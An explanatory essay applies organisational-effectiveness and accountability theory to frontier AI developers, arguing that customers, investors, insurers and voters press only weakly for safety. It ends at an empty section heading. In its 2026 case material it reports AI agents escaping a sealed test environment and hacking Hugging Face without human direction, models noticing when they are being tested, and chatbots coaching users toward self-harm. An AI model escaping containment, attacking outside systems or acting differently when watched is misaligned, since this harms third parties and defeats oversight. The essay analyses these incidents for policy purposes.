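# Who sets safety performance standards for AI developers when market and electoral discipline are weak

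## How organisations without profit or votes are judged

A safety performance standard is a stated criterion for judging an organisation's safety, together with the level that counts as good enough. An example from ordinary industry would be "no more than one serious injury per million hours worked". People disagree about what the standards for frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models) should contain and who should write them. The candidates include the developer itself, its board, an industry body, outside raters, state-approved private verifiers, and several affected groups negotiating together.

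The question of who sets performance standards is less pressing for most organisations because markets or voters already judge them. Market discipline comes from customers, investors, lenders and insurers, who reward good performance and punish bad. Electoral discipline is the pressure voters put on an organisation through the officials who regulate it. Where both are weak, as they arguably are for AI developers' safety performance, the criteria have to come from somewhere else. Charities, hospitals and public agencies have long been in this position, and the people who study them have developed most of the concepts needed to discuss the dispute over AI.

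### What profit does for a firm

A firm's customers usually pay for products they receive themselves, and stop buying if the products disappoint. Profit then gives a regular measure, in a single unit, that anyone can compare with last year's figure or a competitor's. The people who monitor it also gain or lose by it. Martin (1980), in *Multiple Constituencies, Differential Power, and the Question of Effectiveness*, contrasted this with the oversight of human service organisations such as welfare agencies and mental hospitals. Board members of a private corporation share directly in its success or failure, while legislators' fate depends much less on how well the agencies they charter and fund perform.

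Profit is a continuous but incomplete measure of how a business is performing. Ebrahim's *Measuring Social Change* draws on work by the management scholar Marshall Meyer to show that businesses use four broad types of measure (market valuation, accounting measures, non-financial measures and costs), which need not move together. For example, a firm's share price can rise even when the firm makes no profit. Firms keep several measures because the measures do not correlate; if they did, one would be enough. People in business still generally agree that profit matters, but there is no similarly accepted measure for a hospice or a school.

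Organisations that neither seek profit nor answer to voters are hard to judge for three reasons. The people who pay are often not the people served, so a dissatisfied client takes no revenue away. Services are hard to measure, and people disagree about what counts as "doing good". As a result, the management scholars Rosabeth Moss Kanter and David Summers argued in 1987, clients and professionals may judge the quality of a service very differently, and donors may hold yet another standard. Hall (2006) quotes their chapter at length in *Evaluating Foundations (To Whom, for What, and Who Says?)*. For example, a homeless shelter can satisfy its donors with a low cost per bed while its social workers count how many residents find permanent housing and the residents care most about being safe at night.

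Hall adds an older example from the management writer Peter Drucker. Because beds in a mental hospital are scarce and expensive, one could judge the hospital by how fully it uses them, but this would give it a reason to keep patients in. Drucker thought that was about the worst thing one could do to them. Judging the hospital by how many beds are empty is no better, since it can empty them by turning sick people away. Choosing either measure requires a value judgement about what the hospital is for.

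A charity has no owners, and Hall lists five parties to whom it might be accountable: donors, clients, trustees, government funders and the general public, which subsidises it through tax exemption. In the United States, only the governing board and the state's attorney general have legal standing to demand an account. Grantmaking foundations face the least outside pressure because they sell nothing, have no competitors and live off an endowment. Many commission evaluations anyway, but according to Hall, boards ask for proof of results and are indifferent to the findings, while managers press staff to evaluate and then leave the information unused.

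### Several constituencies, several verdicts

Until the late 1970s, most researchers looked for a single answer to whether an organisation was effective. Some compared its results with its goals. Others, following Ephraim Yuchtman and Stanley Seashore, looked at how well it obtained scarce resources from its surroundings. But an organisation's official goals may be only for show, and its managers may disagree about the real ones. An organisation that is good at raising money may also waste it.

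In *Organizational Effectiveness* (1979, published in a journal in 1980), Connolly, Conlon and Deutsch rejected the assumption, shared by both camps, that there is a single verdict on an organisation's performance. The answer to how well an organisation is performing, they wrote, is "inevitably contingent on whom one is asking." They used the word constituency for a group with its own stake in an organisation and its own criteria for judging it, such as staff, funders, users or people exposed to its risks. Under their multiple-constituency approach, there are several verdicts, depending on whose criteria one applies. This goes further than scoring an organisation on several dimensions, since a single judge can rate a hospital high on innovation and middling on staff morale, whereas Connolly and his co-authors wanted several judges, each with separate criteria.

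They chose the word "constituency" over "participant" to include people who have no direct connection to the organisation but still form a view of it and may try to change it. Their examples were the public-interest groups that had begun to press corporations on pollution and on the hiring of women and minorities. Martin's model of a human service organisation, published in the same period, has twelve constituencies. Seven of them are outside the organisation, including legislators, licensing bodies, unions and organised client groups.

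Connolly and colleagues used a domestic heating system to show that even a simple system has no single purpose that an observer could infer from its behaviour. Suppose one person does the furnace's job and another does the thermostat's. The first might describe the purpose as burning as much fuel as possible without exceeding an upper temperature, and the second as burning as little as possible without falling below a lower one. Both descriptions fit what the system does, but one person treats as a constraint what the other treats as the goal. Similarly, someone who lives next to an organisation's plant sees safety as the organisation's purpose, while a shareholder sees it as a constraint.

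Some studies suggest that constituencies do disagree about how effective an organisation is. Connolly and colleagues pointed to a 1976 study of 110 public agencies by Joseph Molnar and David Rogers, in which three ratings of effectiveness did not converge. Molnar and Rogers blamed conceptual and methodological problems, and the result alone cannot show that constituencies disagree, because poor measurement would also produce ratings that differ. Martin reports stronger evidence from David Whetten's research on manpower agencies, which help people into work. When the professional staff thought their programme effective, its central administrators thought it ineffective, and vice versa. Random error would weaken the relation between the two sets of ratings but would not normally reverse it.

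In 1997 Robert Herman and David Renz extended the question to 64 charities, collecting separate judgements of each from several of its constituencies. These groups often disagreed. Campbell and Lambright (2016), in *Program Performance and Multiple Constituency Theory*, cite the study as one of six in which constituencies defined effectiveness differently. They found a less sharp divide in their own survey of 48 funders and 109 staff of service providers in six counties of New York State, which included forty follow-up interviews. Funders and providers shared some of their reasons for measuring performance and differed on others. Disagreement between constituencies is therefore common, but its extent varies and has to be established case by case.

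An organisation can also influence how it is judged. Connolly and colleagues describe a university that gradually shifts from training people for local employers towards research, so that the judgements of federal funding agencies and other scholars come to matter more to it than those of alumni and the surrounding town. They also note that an organisation can satisfy a constituency when that constituency has a decision to make and neglect it in between.

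### Whose criteria count

If the verdicts differ, somebody has to decide how to respond. *A Comparison of Multiple Constituency Models of Organizational Effectiveness* (Zammuto, 1984) groups the answers into four families: relativistic, power, social justice and evolutionary.

Connolly and colleagues took the relativistic position that an evaluation should report every constituency's verdict and rank none above another, because they thought it arbitrary to label one perspective correct in advance.

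On the power view, the criteria that count are those of whoever can impose them. Johannes Pennings and Paul Goodman wrote of a "dominant coalition", a group inside the organisation that has agreed on a shared set of criteria through bargaining and is strong enough to enforce them. This view often describes accurately how organisations are judged. Campbell and Lambright note that funders' reporting requirements largely determine what charities measure, because the charities need the money. Martin describes a subtler influence, in which outside bodies that control resources affect the choice of an agency's chief administrators and so tend to get people whose values resemble their own. The power view is much weaker as a guide to how organisations should be judged, since the clients of a prison or a mental hospital may have no power at all and still have a claim to be heard.

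In 1978, Michael Keeley proposed judging an organisation by how its worst-off participants fare, a criterion of justice he borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. He started from the idea that an organisation must return enough benefit to its participants to keep them cooperating. Connolly and colleagues objected that this rule would require calling a prison highly ineffective because its prisoners were dissatisfied. The objection is a good one for prisons, where some of the dissatisfaction is intended, but it has less force where the worst-off are bystanders who did nothing to deserve the harm and never agreed to bear it.

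Zammuto's own answer, in *Assessing Organizational Effectiveness*, is the evolutionary one. It describes organisations as continually becoming effective, because constituencies' needs and expectations change, as do the constraints on what an organisation can do. On this view, what matters is whether the organisation can adapt to keep satisfying its constituencies, and a good score this year is weak evidence that it can.

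An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the choice. Three constituencies rate two organisations from 0 to 10. The first two constituencies, say an investor and a large customer, supply resources. The third supplies nothing and is exposed to harm. In that order, they give organisation A 9, 8 and 3, and organisation B 6, 6 and 6.

| Rule | A (9, 8, 3) | B (6, 6, 6) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
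| Separate verdicts | preferred by two | preferred by one | none declared |
| Plain average | 6.7 | 6.0 | A |
| Weights by resources (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 8.0 | 6.0 | A |
| Lowest score | 3 | 6 | B |

The ranking in the example changes only because the rule for combining scores changes, since nobody disputes a fact about either organisation. For B to overtake A in the weighted average, the exposed group, which bears the harm, would need about 46% of the total weight, if the other two groups kept their relative weights of five to four. Few arrangements that allot influence by contribution would give it that much. The evolutionary answer is not in the table because it cannot be worked out from six scores taken at one moment. It also depends, for instance, on whether the people who gave A a 3 are likely to win a lawsuit or a new law against it.

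Averaging the scores also assumes that a 6 from one constituency means the same as a 6 from another. The difficulties Herman and Renz identified in judging charities included a lack of agreed standards and doubts about whether reviewers assess organisations consistently. If investors mark generously and neighbours harshly, a precisely calculated average would still measure very little.

Zammuto concluded that effectiveness is "fundamentally a values-based concept" (quoted in Campbell and Lambright). Evaluators make value judgements when they select the constituencies, when they weight them, and when they draw recommendations from the result. Salancik (1984) disagreed in *A Single Value Function for Evaluating Organizations with Multiple Constituencies*, published in the same journal issue. He argued that a single social measure is logically possible if one evaluates outcomes by how they relate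 to one another and leaves out constituents' preferences. But the argument doesn't provide a measure that a charity or a regulator could apply.

### The case for a single objective

The best-known criticism of stakeholder theory is from the economist Michael Jensen, who argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001) that an organisation with many objectives has none. A manager who must please investors, staff, customers and neighbours has no way to choose when their interests conflict. Any decision will serve one of these groups, so the manager can defend it, and it becomes very hard to say that the manager has failed. Jensen's alternative, "enlightened value maximization", keeps much of the attention to these groups but makes the firm's long-run value the criterion for every trade-off.

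Connolly and colleagues had outlined a different approach two decades earlier. To them, asking whether General Motors was more effective than the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare seemed like asking whether an elephant was more effective than a giraffe. Both animals are at least minimally adapted to their surroundings, and we can learn more by studying how each one copes than by looking for a scale to rank them. In their view, evaluators can keep several judgements of effectiveness without combining them into one.

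The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people. An assessor can publish three verdicts, but a manager with one budget has to choose one course of action. Jensen is right about the manager, and his point extends to anyone who must decide yes or no, such as an official considering a licence application. But the value of the firm is not necessarily the right criterion for making that choice. A charity or a public agency has no such value to maximise. In a firm, people who cannot buy, invest or sue have almost no effect on its value, so the criterion gives them a weight close to zero, lower even than the 0.1 in the example above.

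An organisation can be judged pass or fail without a common scale, as the furnace example suggests. Each constituency sets a floor, and the organisation passes if it clears all of them. With every floor at 5, A fails and B passes, and nobody has to say how many points of investor satisfaction are worth one point of safety. The difficulty is then deciding how high to set the floors. A constituency that loses nothing from a high floor has every reason to ask for one, and if the floors are high enough, no organisation can clear them all. Someone must therefore settle the levels, by authority or by bargaining, whether in public or on a board with seats for the different groups.

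### Measuring what an organisation does, or what results

Whoever sets a standard must also decide what to measure. A process measure records what an organisation does, and an outcome measure records the results. In a hospital, the share of staff who wash their hands between patients is a process measure, and the number of infections patients catch on the ward is an outcome measure. Ebrahim mentions that the research literature also includes measures of structure, which assess an organisation's capacity to do the work, such as whether it has qualified staff or suitable equipment.

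Outcomes are often unusable for judging these organisations, even though they are what people care about. Ebrahim explains why using the "logic model", a chain that charities and aid agencies use in planning. Inputs such as money and staff make activities possible. Activities produce outputs, the goods or services delivered. Outputs are supposed to change individual lives and, eventually, society. The organisation largely controls the first half of this chain, much as a business does, but the second half happens outside it, where many other causes are at work. To claim an impact there, the organisation has to show that its own work made the difference, not just that an improvement followed.

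Ebrahim argues that what an organisation should measure depends on how uncertain the link between cause and effect is and how much control the organisation has over the outcome. A clinic giving a well-tested vaccine can reasonably answer for how many of its patients later fall ill. A group campaigning against corruption knows far less about what works, and courts, newspapers and political parties also affect the result. It would do better to count its investigations than to claim credit for a cleaner government. Ebrahim anticipates the objection that unless organisations measure outcomes, nobody will know whether they make a difference, and answers that claiming credit for changes beyond their control wastes scarce resources and provides no useful information.

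Outcome measures work poorly for rare disasters, even when an organisation has good control over its outcomes. Suppose one plant has a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1 per cent chance. The first will avoid one for ten years about 90 per cent of the time, and the second about 99 per cent of the time. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore hardly helps an observer tell them apart, although the first plant is ten times as dangerous. Anyone judging their safety has to rely heavily on near misses, tests and process measures.

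Process measures can lead people to attend to rules at the expense of their work. Ebrahim opens with the philosopher Onora O'Neill's warning that targets and reporting rules in public services were creating this culture of compliance among doctors, teachers and police officers. He finds limited evidence that reporting has much improved performance among charities and social enterprises, although talk of accountability and impact had been growing there for over a decade when he wrote. He proposes that managers specify the terms on which others hold them to account. Managers know best what they can control, but they also have the most to gain from picking measures on which they already do well. An outsider can use Ebrahim's two conditions to partly check that choice by asking whether an organisation that reports only its activities really lacks the knowledge or control to report more.

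### Who may hold power to account

A standard is only advice if no one has the right to enforce it. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) define accountability as a relationship in which some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them and to impose sanctions if they have not. Both sides must recognise the standards and the right to judge as legitimate. Accountability in this sense works after the fact, although the prospect of a sanction can deter beforehand. A veto stops an action before it happens, so it belongs to a separate category, checks and balances.

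They find two traditional answers to the question of who has the right to hold power-holders accountable. Under delegation, power-holders answer to those who entrusted them with power, as an employee answers to an employer or a trustee to the terms of the trust. Under participation, they answer to those whom their actions affect. In a democracy, elections provide both kinds of accountability, because the voters who confer power are broadly the people who live under it. Elsewhere, these are different groups. The World Bank answers by delegation to the governments that fund it, but under participation it would answer to poor people in the countries where it lends. Its critics are right that it is unaccountable to those people, and its officials are right that its funders supervise it closely.

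Neither delegation nor participation settles who should have a say over a private firm that affects the whole world. Stockholders delegate power to the firm's managers, but Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect stockholders to object to conduct that benefits the firm at the expense of outsiders. Participation lets in too many people. If being affected were enough, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at the meetings of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel.

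So they list seven mechanisms that already operate in world politics. Elections are not among them, because there is no global electorate. The first four mechanisms in the table below rest mainly on delegation and the last three on participation.

| Mechanism | Who holds the power-holder to account | What the power-holder stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors in the same organisation | Career prospects |
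| Supervisory | States, over the bodies they set up | Freedom to act, or office |
| Fiscal | Funders | Budget |
| Legal | Courts | Authority, or liberty |
| Market | Investors and consumers | Sales and cheap capital |
| Peer | Similar organisations | Cooperation and support |
| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | Prestige |

Each mechanism puts a different group in charge, and those who would hold the powerful to account need some power of their own. Grant and Keohane acknowledge that the result is haphazard, because nothing guarantees that the abuses that come to public attention are the worst ones. The accusers can also be wrong. In 1995 the environmental group Greenpeace claimed that the Brent Spar, a Shell oil installation in the North Sea, held 5,000 tons of oil, and its campaign badly damaged Shell's reputation. Greenpeace later admitted that this figure was far too high,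 and an independent marine certification body broadly confirmed Shell's original estimate.

Market, peer and reputational accountability all depend on widely available information, though Grant and Keohane add that transparency achieves little without standards and someone able to impose sanctions fairly consistently. Firms answer to the courts and regulators of the states that charter them, but at the global level they face mainly market and reputational pressure, which is uneven. Nike, which had not necessarily broken any law, came under heavy criticism in the late 1990s for conditions in its contractors' factories, because consumers knew the brand and could refuse to buy it. A company the public barely knows can expect much less of this pressure.

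## Why customers, investors and voters press weakly for AI safety

Shoppers who objected to conditions in Nike's contractors' factories could easily buy another brand. A frontier AI developer's customers, its investors and the voters of the country where it operates are in a weaker position. Economists worked out most of the reasons for other industries, and the events of 2026 are the first chance to see how far they hold for AI.

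### What buyers can see

In economics, a credence good is a product with an important quality that buyers cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is a standard example, because a driver whose car now runs well still does not know whether the garage replaced a part that still worked. By contrast, shoppers can check a shirt's size before they pay and find out whether it lasts by wearing it.

Customers mostly can't judge an AI model's safety by using it. A customer learns within days whether a model writes good code. But if a model would do something dangerous once in ten million sessions, almost every customer will have the same experience with it as with a model that never would. A developer that spends more on safety therefore has trouble charging more for a safer model, and still has to compete on price and ability with developers that spend less.

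Even developers can only partly assess how safe their models are. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes a draft prospectus in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, admitted that its models may notice when it is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Outsiders also tend to learn of failures late. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, OpenAI and other developers have often disclosed breakouts by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) weeks or months afterwards, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

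### Harm to people outside the sale

Even customers who could see a danger might not mind it much, because other people would bear most of the harm. If someone uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, but the model still works for the developer's other customers. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders, such as factory smoke, an externality. Grant and Keohane doubted whether stockholders would object to this kind of harm, and the same doubt applies to customers.

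Customers have a stronger motive to press for safety when they or people close to them are the victims. Parents can cancel a chatbot that has harmed their child, and a company will complain if an AI agent deletes its files. Market pressure will therefore probably do more to improve reliability and reduce harm to users than to prevent catastrophic misuse, and a developer could neglect such misuse while earning a good reputation for reliability and user safety.

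### Losses larger than the company

The law can make a company pay for harm to outsiders, which gives its owners a reason to prevent that harm. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so the incentive stops growing once the harm exceeds the value of the company. Lawyers and economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of causing $20 trillion of harm. A safeguard costing $20 billion a year would halve that chance.

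| Per year | Society | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm happens | $20 trillion | at most $1 trillion |
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $100 billion | at most $5 billion |
| Expected loss with the safeguard | $50 billion | at most $2.5 billion |
| Saving from the safeguard | $50 billion | at most $2.5 billion |
| Saving minus the $20 billion cost | $30 billion gain | at least $17.5 billion loss |

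The safeguard's benefit to society is more than twice its cost, but the owners decline it. Owners gain from a safeguard only if it costs less than the reduction in the probability of harm multiplied by the firm's value, whereas the benefit to society is that reduction multiplied by the size of the harm. This firm would have to be worth $8 trillion before its owners would buy the safeguard for their own protection.

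The example may understate owners' incentive to prevent harm. Pension funds and index funds invest across the whole economy, so a $20 trillion harm would cost them far more than their stake in one developer. Founders may care about more than money, and a frightening near miss could drive customers away. The example could also overstate the incentive, because it assumes that courts would trace the harm to the developer and take everything it has. The cap makes no difference to smaller harms, since a $1 billion judgment costs a $1 trillion firm the full $1 billion. Liability can therefore discipline a developer over everyday injuries but do little to prevent the worst ones.

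An investor choosing between an AI company's shares and its bonds has no financial reason to consider the risk of human extinction, because neither would pay out afterward. The blogger thezvi compared the two in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and remarked that Anthropic might kill everyone, "but in that case the stock and the bond perform identically".

### Effort moves to what is measured

Market pressure can also make safety worse. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. One of their examples was the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. This would reward teachers only for the skills that tests cover, so they would spend more time on those and less on things like curiosity and creative thinking, which are hard to test.

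In the simplest version, the employee has no preference between tasks A and B and earns a separate hourly bonus for each. If the bonuses differ, the employee will spend every hour on the better-paid task. If the employer cannot measure work on B, it cannot pay a bonus for it, so even a small bonus for A leaves B undone. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who needs both tasks done may do better to pay a fixed salary and rely on the employee's willingness to do some of each.

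A frontier developer is in a similar position to the teacher, and its customers and investors are in the employer's. They can track its revenue and its models' scores on tests of ability, but not its safety. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic wrote in the draft prospectus that new models drive its usage and revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. It described the returns on its safety spending as unclear. Anthropic had separately disclosed that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. That figure doesn't show whether safety gets too little, because nobody has established the right share and the week may not have been typical.

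Fixed costs make it more expensive for an AI developer to slow down, because it still has to pay them if a safety pause reduces sales. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is delivered, which it expects in December 2026. Its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, and the company warned that slow growth could strain its finances, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports.

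The same model also applies within safety, which limits the obvious remedy of measuring safety and rewarding it. If customers chose developers by how often their AI systems refuse dangerous requests, developers would work on refusals and perhaps neglect problems that nobody knows how to measure.

### The Hugging Face break-in and its aftermath

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents in an environment it meant to be sealed off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's servers without human direction. OpenAI later described the attack as a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. Customers could not have discovered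 the problem by using ChatGPT, and the victim was another company.

Customers do switch AI developers, sometimes quickly, but thezvi's account of the third quarter suggests that they switch for more capable models rather than for safety. Anthropic presents itself as the safety-first developer, so it would probably have gained if many customers had left OpenAI over the incident. Instead, thezvi reported, it struggled relative to OpenAI. Its revenue was about $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months, which was slow by its own standards. The blogger mostly attributed this to the products, because people disliked several of the Claude models and OpenAI's new one was impressive. A newer Claude model had since taken the lead, so thezvi expected Anthropic to recover.

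This is one commentator's judgement, and growth alone does not show that customers were indifferent, because OpenAI might have grown faster without the incident. Businesses that have built software around one model cannot easily leave within three months, and those that wanted to leave had no clearly safer alternative, since other leading developers had disclosed breakouts too. Large customers have more leverage over safety practices, if they choose to use it. Two of them supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and were not tied to long-term contracts, according to L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

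Developers have sometimes held back voluntarily. The L.A. Times reports that in late September OpenAI delayed a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled that the company would not go ahead with a stock-market listing amid mounting safety risks. Both decisions had a commercial cost. But OpenAI delayed the model because of safety evaluations, before the public had used it, so the delay is better evidence of self-restraint, or of worry about courts and regulators, than of pressure from customers.

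### What investors did with the warnings

Anthropic's listing was a more direct test, because the company told investors about the danger in writing. Its public filing of 26 October devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Risks took up about 80 of the earlier draft's 261 main pages, compared with about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which also develops AI and listed in June.

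Investors still wanted the shares, placing orders for about six times the number on offer, an analyst told The National (*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut*, 2026). On 19 November the shares rose from their IPO price of $83 to close at $97.17, on a day when the main US indexes fell by more than 2 per cent, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. The closing price valued Anthropic at $1.27 trillion on the shares then outstanding, or about $1.75 trillion including shares it has promised but not yet issued. Its previous private funding round had valued it at $965 billion.

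A long list of risks is a weak signal because companies going public commonly disclose many of them, as the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News, and doing so helps protect them from later claims that they misled investors. After a close reading of Anthropic's filing, thezvi thought the company had played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Investors may have made some allowance for the risks, since the offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and it had earlier sought about $2 trillion. But they were also worried about the cost of AI infrastructure and an upheaval at the chipmaker Nvidia, and these effects cannot be separated.

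Investors have reason to fear failures that interrupt growth. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the L.A. Times that the more immediate issue was what "model misbehavior" would mean for developers' ability to scale. That concern gives a developer a reason to prevent incidents that frighten customers or bring in regulators, but not to spend much on preventing harms that would exceed its own value. Anthropic shareholders who want stronger safety measures can do little except sell, because the founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. Lenders have given no clearer signal. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, but the rating may reflect the company's enormous computing bills as well as any safety concerns.

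Anthropic was more hopeful, writing in its draft prospectus that building safe systems was a collective responsibility and that "the market will reward it". In the final filing, it also warned that other developers might not adopt similar measures. Investors have so far rewarded Anthropic, but the company both talks about safety and grows very fast, and it is unclear from the share price which of the two they were paying for.

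### Insurers

Insurance could in principle make a developer's owners pay for the full risk to society. In the trillion-dollar example, an insurer covering all the harm would charge at least $100 billion a year and could cut the premium by $50 billion if the developer installed the safeguard. The developer would then have a clear financial reason to spend $20 billion on it.

No insurer can make that offer. The reinsurer Munich Re sells up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is 1/400,000 of the harm in the example. The head of Testudo, an insurer specialising in AI, said that the largest developers would willingly buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned in its filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic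 incident.

Insurers' main difficulty is that many claims could arrive together. *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, quotes an executive at the broker Aon who thought that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. They cannot price the risk that a fault in a widely used model will produce thousands of claims at once, because ordinary liability insurance assumes that losses are largely independent.

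Many insurers are preparing to stop covering part of the risk from AI. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording in the United States, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability policies. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, and the third applies to injury and damage under product liability cover (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). A lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies come up for renewal. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has called such exclusions a "backward step" and will advise clients to look elsewhere for cover.

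These exclusions affect the many businesses that use AI as well as those that build it. An insurer that excludes AI no longer has a reason to check whether a model is safe. But the business using the model must then bear the loss itself, so it may start asking the developer for better evidence that it is safe. Insurers that do cover AI often run simulated tests first, a modest form of audit. Insurance is now a weak check on developers, but it could become a real one for mid-sized losses.

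### California's suit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and how the company develops and tests its models. Reuters reports that it was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading consumers about how safely it tests models and of creating a public nuisance, which in law means conduct that endangers or obstructs the public at large. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem that every major developer has identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed.

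Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from those he considers unlawful. An order to change practices avoids the judgment-proof problem because it can require a safeguard directly, even if the potential harm far exceeds the company's value. But a claim that OpenAI misled consumers depends on what the company promised, so a developer that had promised less would be less exposed to such a claim. The public nuisance claim does not depend on promises, but no court has yet ruled on it in this case.

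Most other suits concern harm to users or people near them, where one would expect the most pressure. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June over ChatGPT, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In October, eight states alleged that the chatbot had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Private plaintiffs have filed more than 30 suits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

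By suing OpenAI, Bonta acted against California's short-term financial interest. The state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta is elected, so the suit is also a form of electoral discipline, and it does not require a new law.

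### Voters and campaign money

In the NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterms, two-thirds of American voters said that AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The question measured general worry among people who voted, not support for a particular rule on developers. Voters also did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Officials can therefore safely disappoint voters on AI.

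Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, but HR NEWS attributes that backlash more to electricity bills than to abstract fears about the technology. A candidate can satisfy such voters by opposing a local data centre, without taking a position on how OpenAI tests its agents.

The largest AI campaign groups got much of their money from the AI industry. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* traced Leading the Future's funds to donors including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised.

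| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The win rates in NDTV Profit's figures are a poor guide to what voters wanted, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The groups also did not directly test voters' views in November. HR NEWS cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Most of the money went into primaries. The best-known was in New York in June, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost.

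Supporters of AI regulation did better in November. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, the architects of two of the broadest state AI laws. Republican Senator Darline Graham lost in South Carolina despite millions of dollars from committees linked to Leading the Future. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler treat the results as a warning to politicians who ally themselves with the industry (*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*). But Democrats won widely that night, so it is unclear how many of these races the issue of AI decided. Some candidates backed by Leading the Future also came out for regulation, which suggests that its money bought less agreement than its donors hoped.

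OpenAI's staff had a more visible effect. After the Bores race, Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid heavy opposition from employees. A developer badly needs its staff, and OpenAI's did not have to wait for an election to object.

### State laws without a federal one

Concern about AI has led to laws mainly in the states. California's SB 53, which Wiener wrote and the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and to publish a frontier safety framework, which lists the model capabilities that trigger each safeguard. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, roughly equal to eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Bores championed, takes effect in January 2027.

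Congress has passed no equivalent. Some members have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, but a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome determined opposition, and the president can veto it, so blocking regulation is much easier than passing it. Part of the industry also wants a federal law that would override the states' rules. A bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed one such attempt in November 2025 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025).

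People outside the United States have no vote on how it regulates AI developers, although AI systems built there can harm them. The families in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, for example, cannot help elect OpenAI's regulators, though they can sue the company.

### Where the pressure is growing

Customers exert the least pressure over catastrophic risks, and there is no sign in 2026 that this is changing. A more serious incident could change it, but only if buyers could identify a safer developer. Investors are a little more demanding because incidents can now affect a traded share price. But they care about safety only as far as it affects the company's value, and a stock market listing also increases the pressure to keep growing.

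Electoral discipline is getting stronger, though mostly outside Congress. State attorneys general can already sue under general consumer protection and nuisance law, and they have begun to do so over harm to people who never bought the product. If California Attorney General Rob Bonta wins an order governing how OpenAI tests its models, a judge will need to know what adequate testing is. Consumer protection law has no technical standard for testing AI agents, and the most detailed standards now available are those developers have written for themselves.

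## Developers that write their own safety criteria

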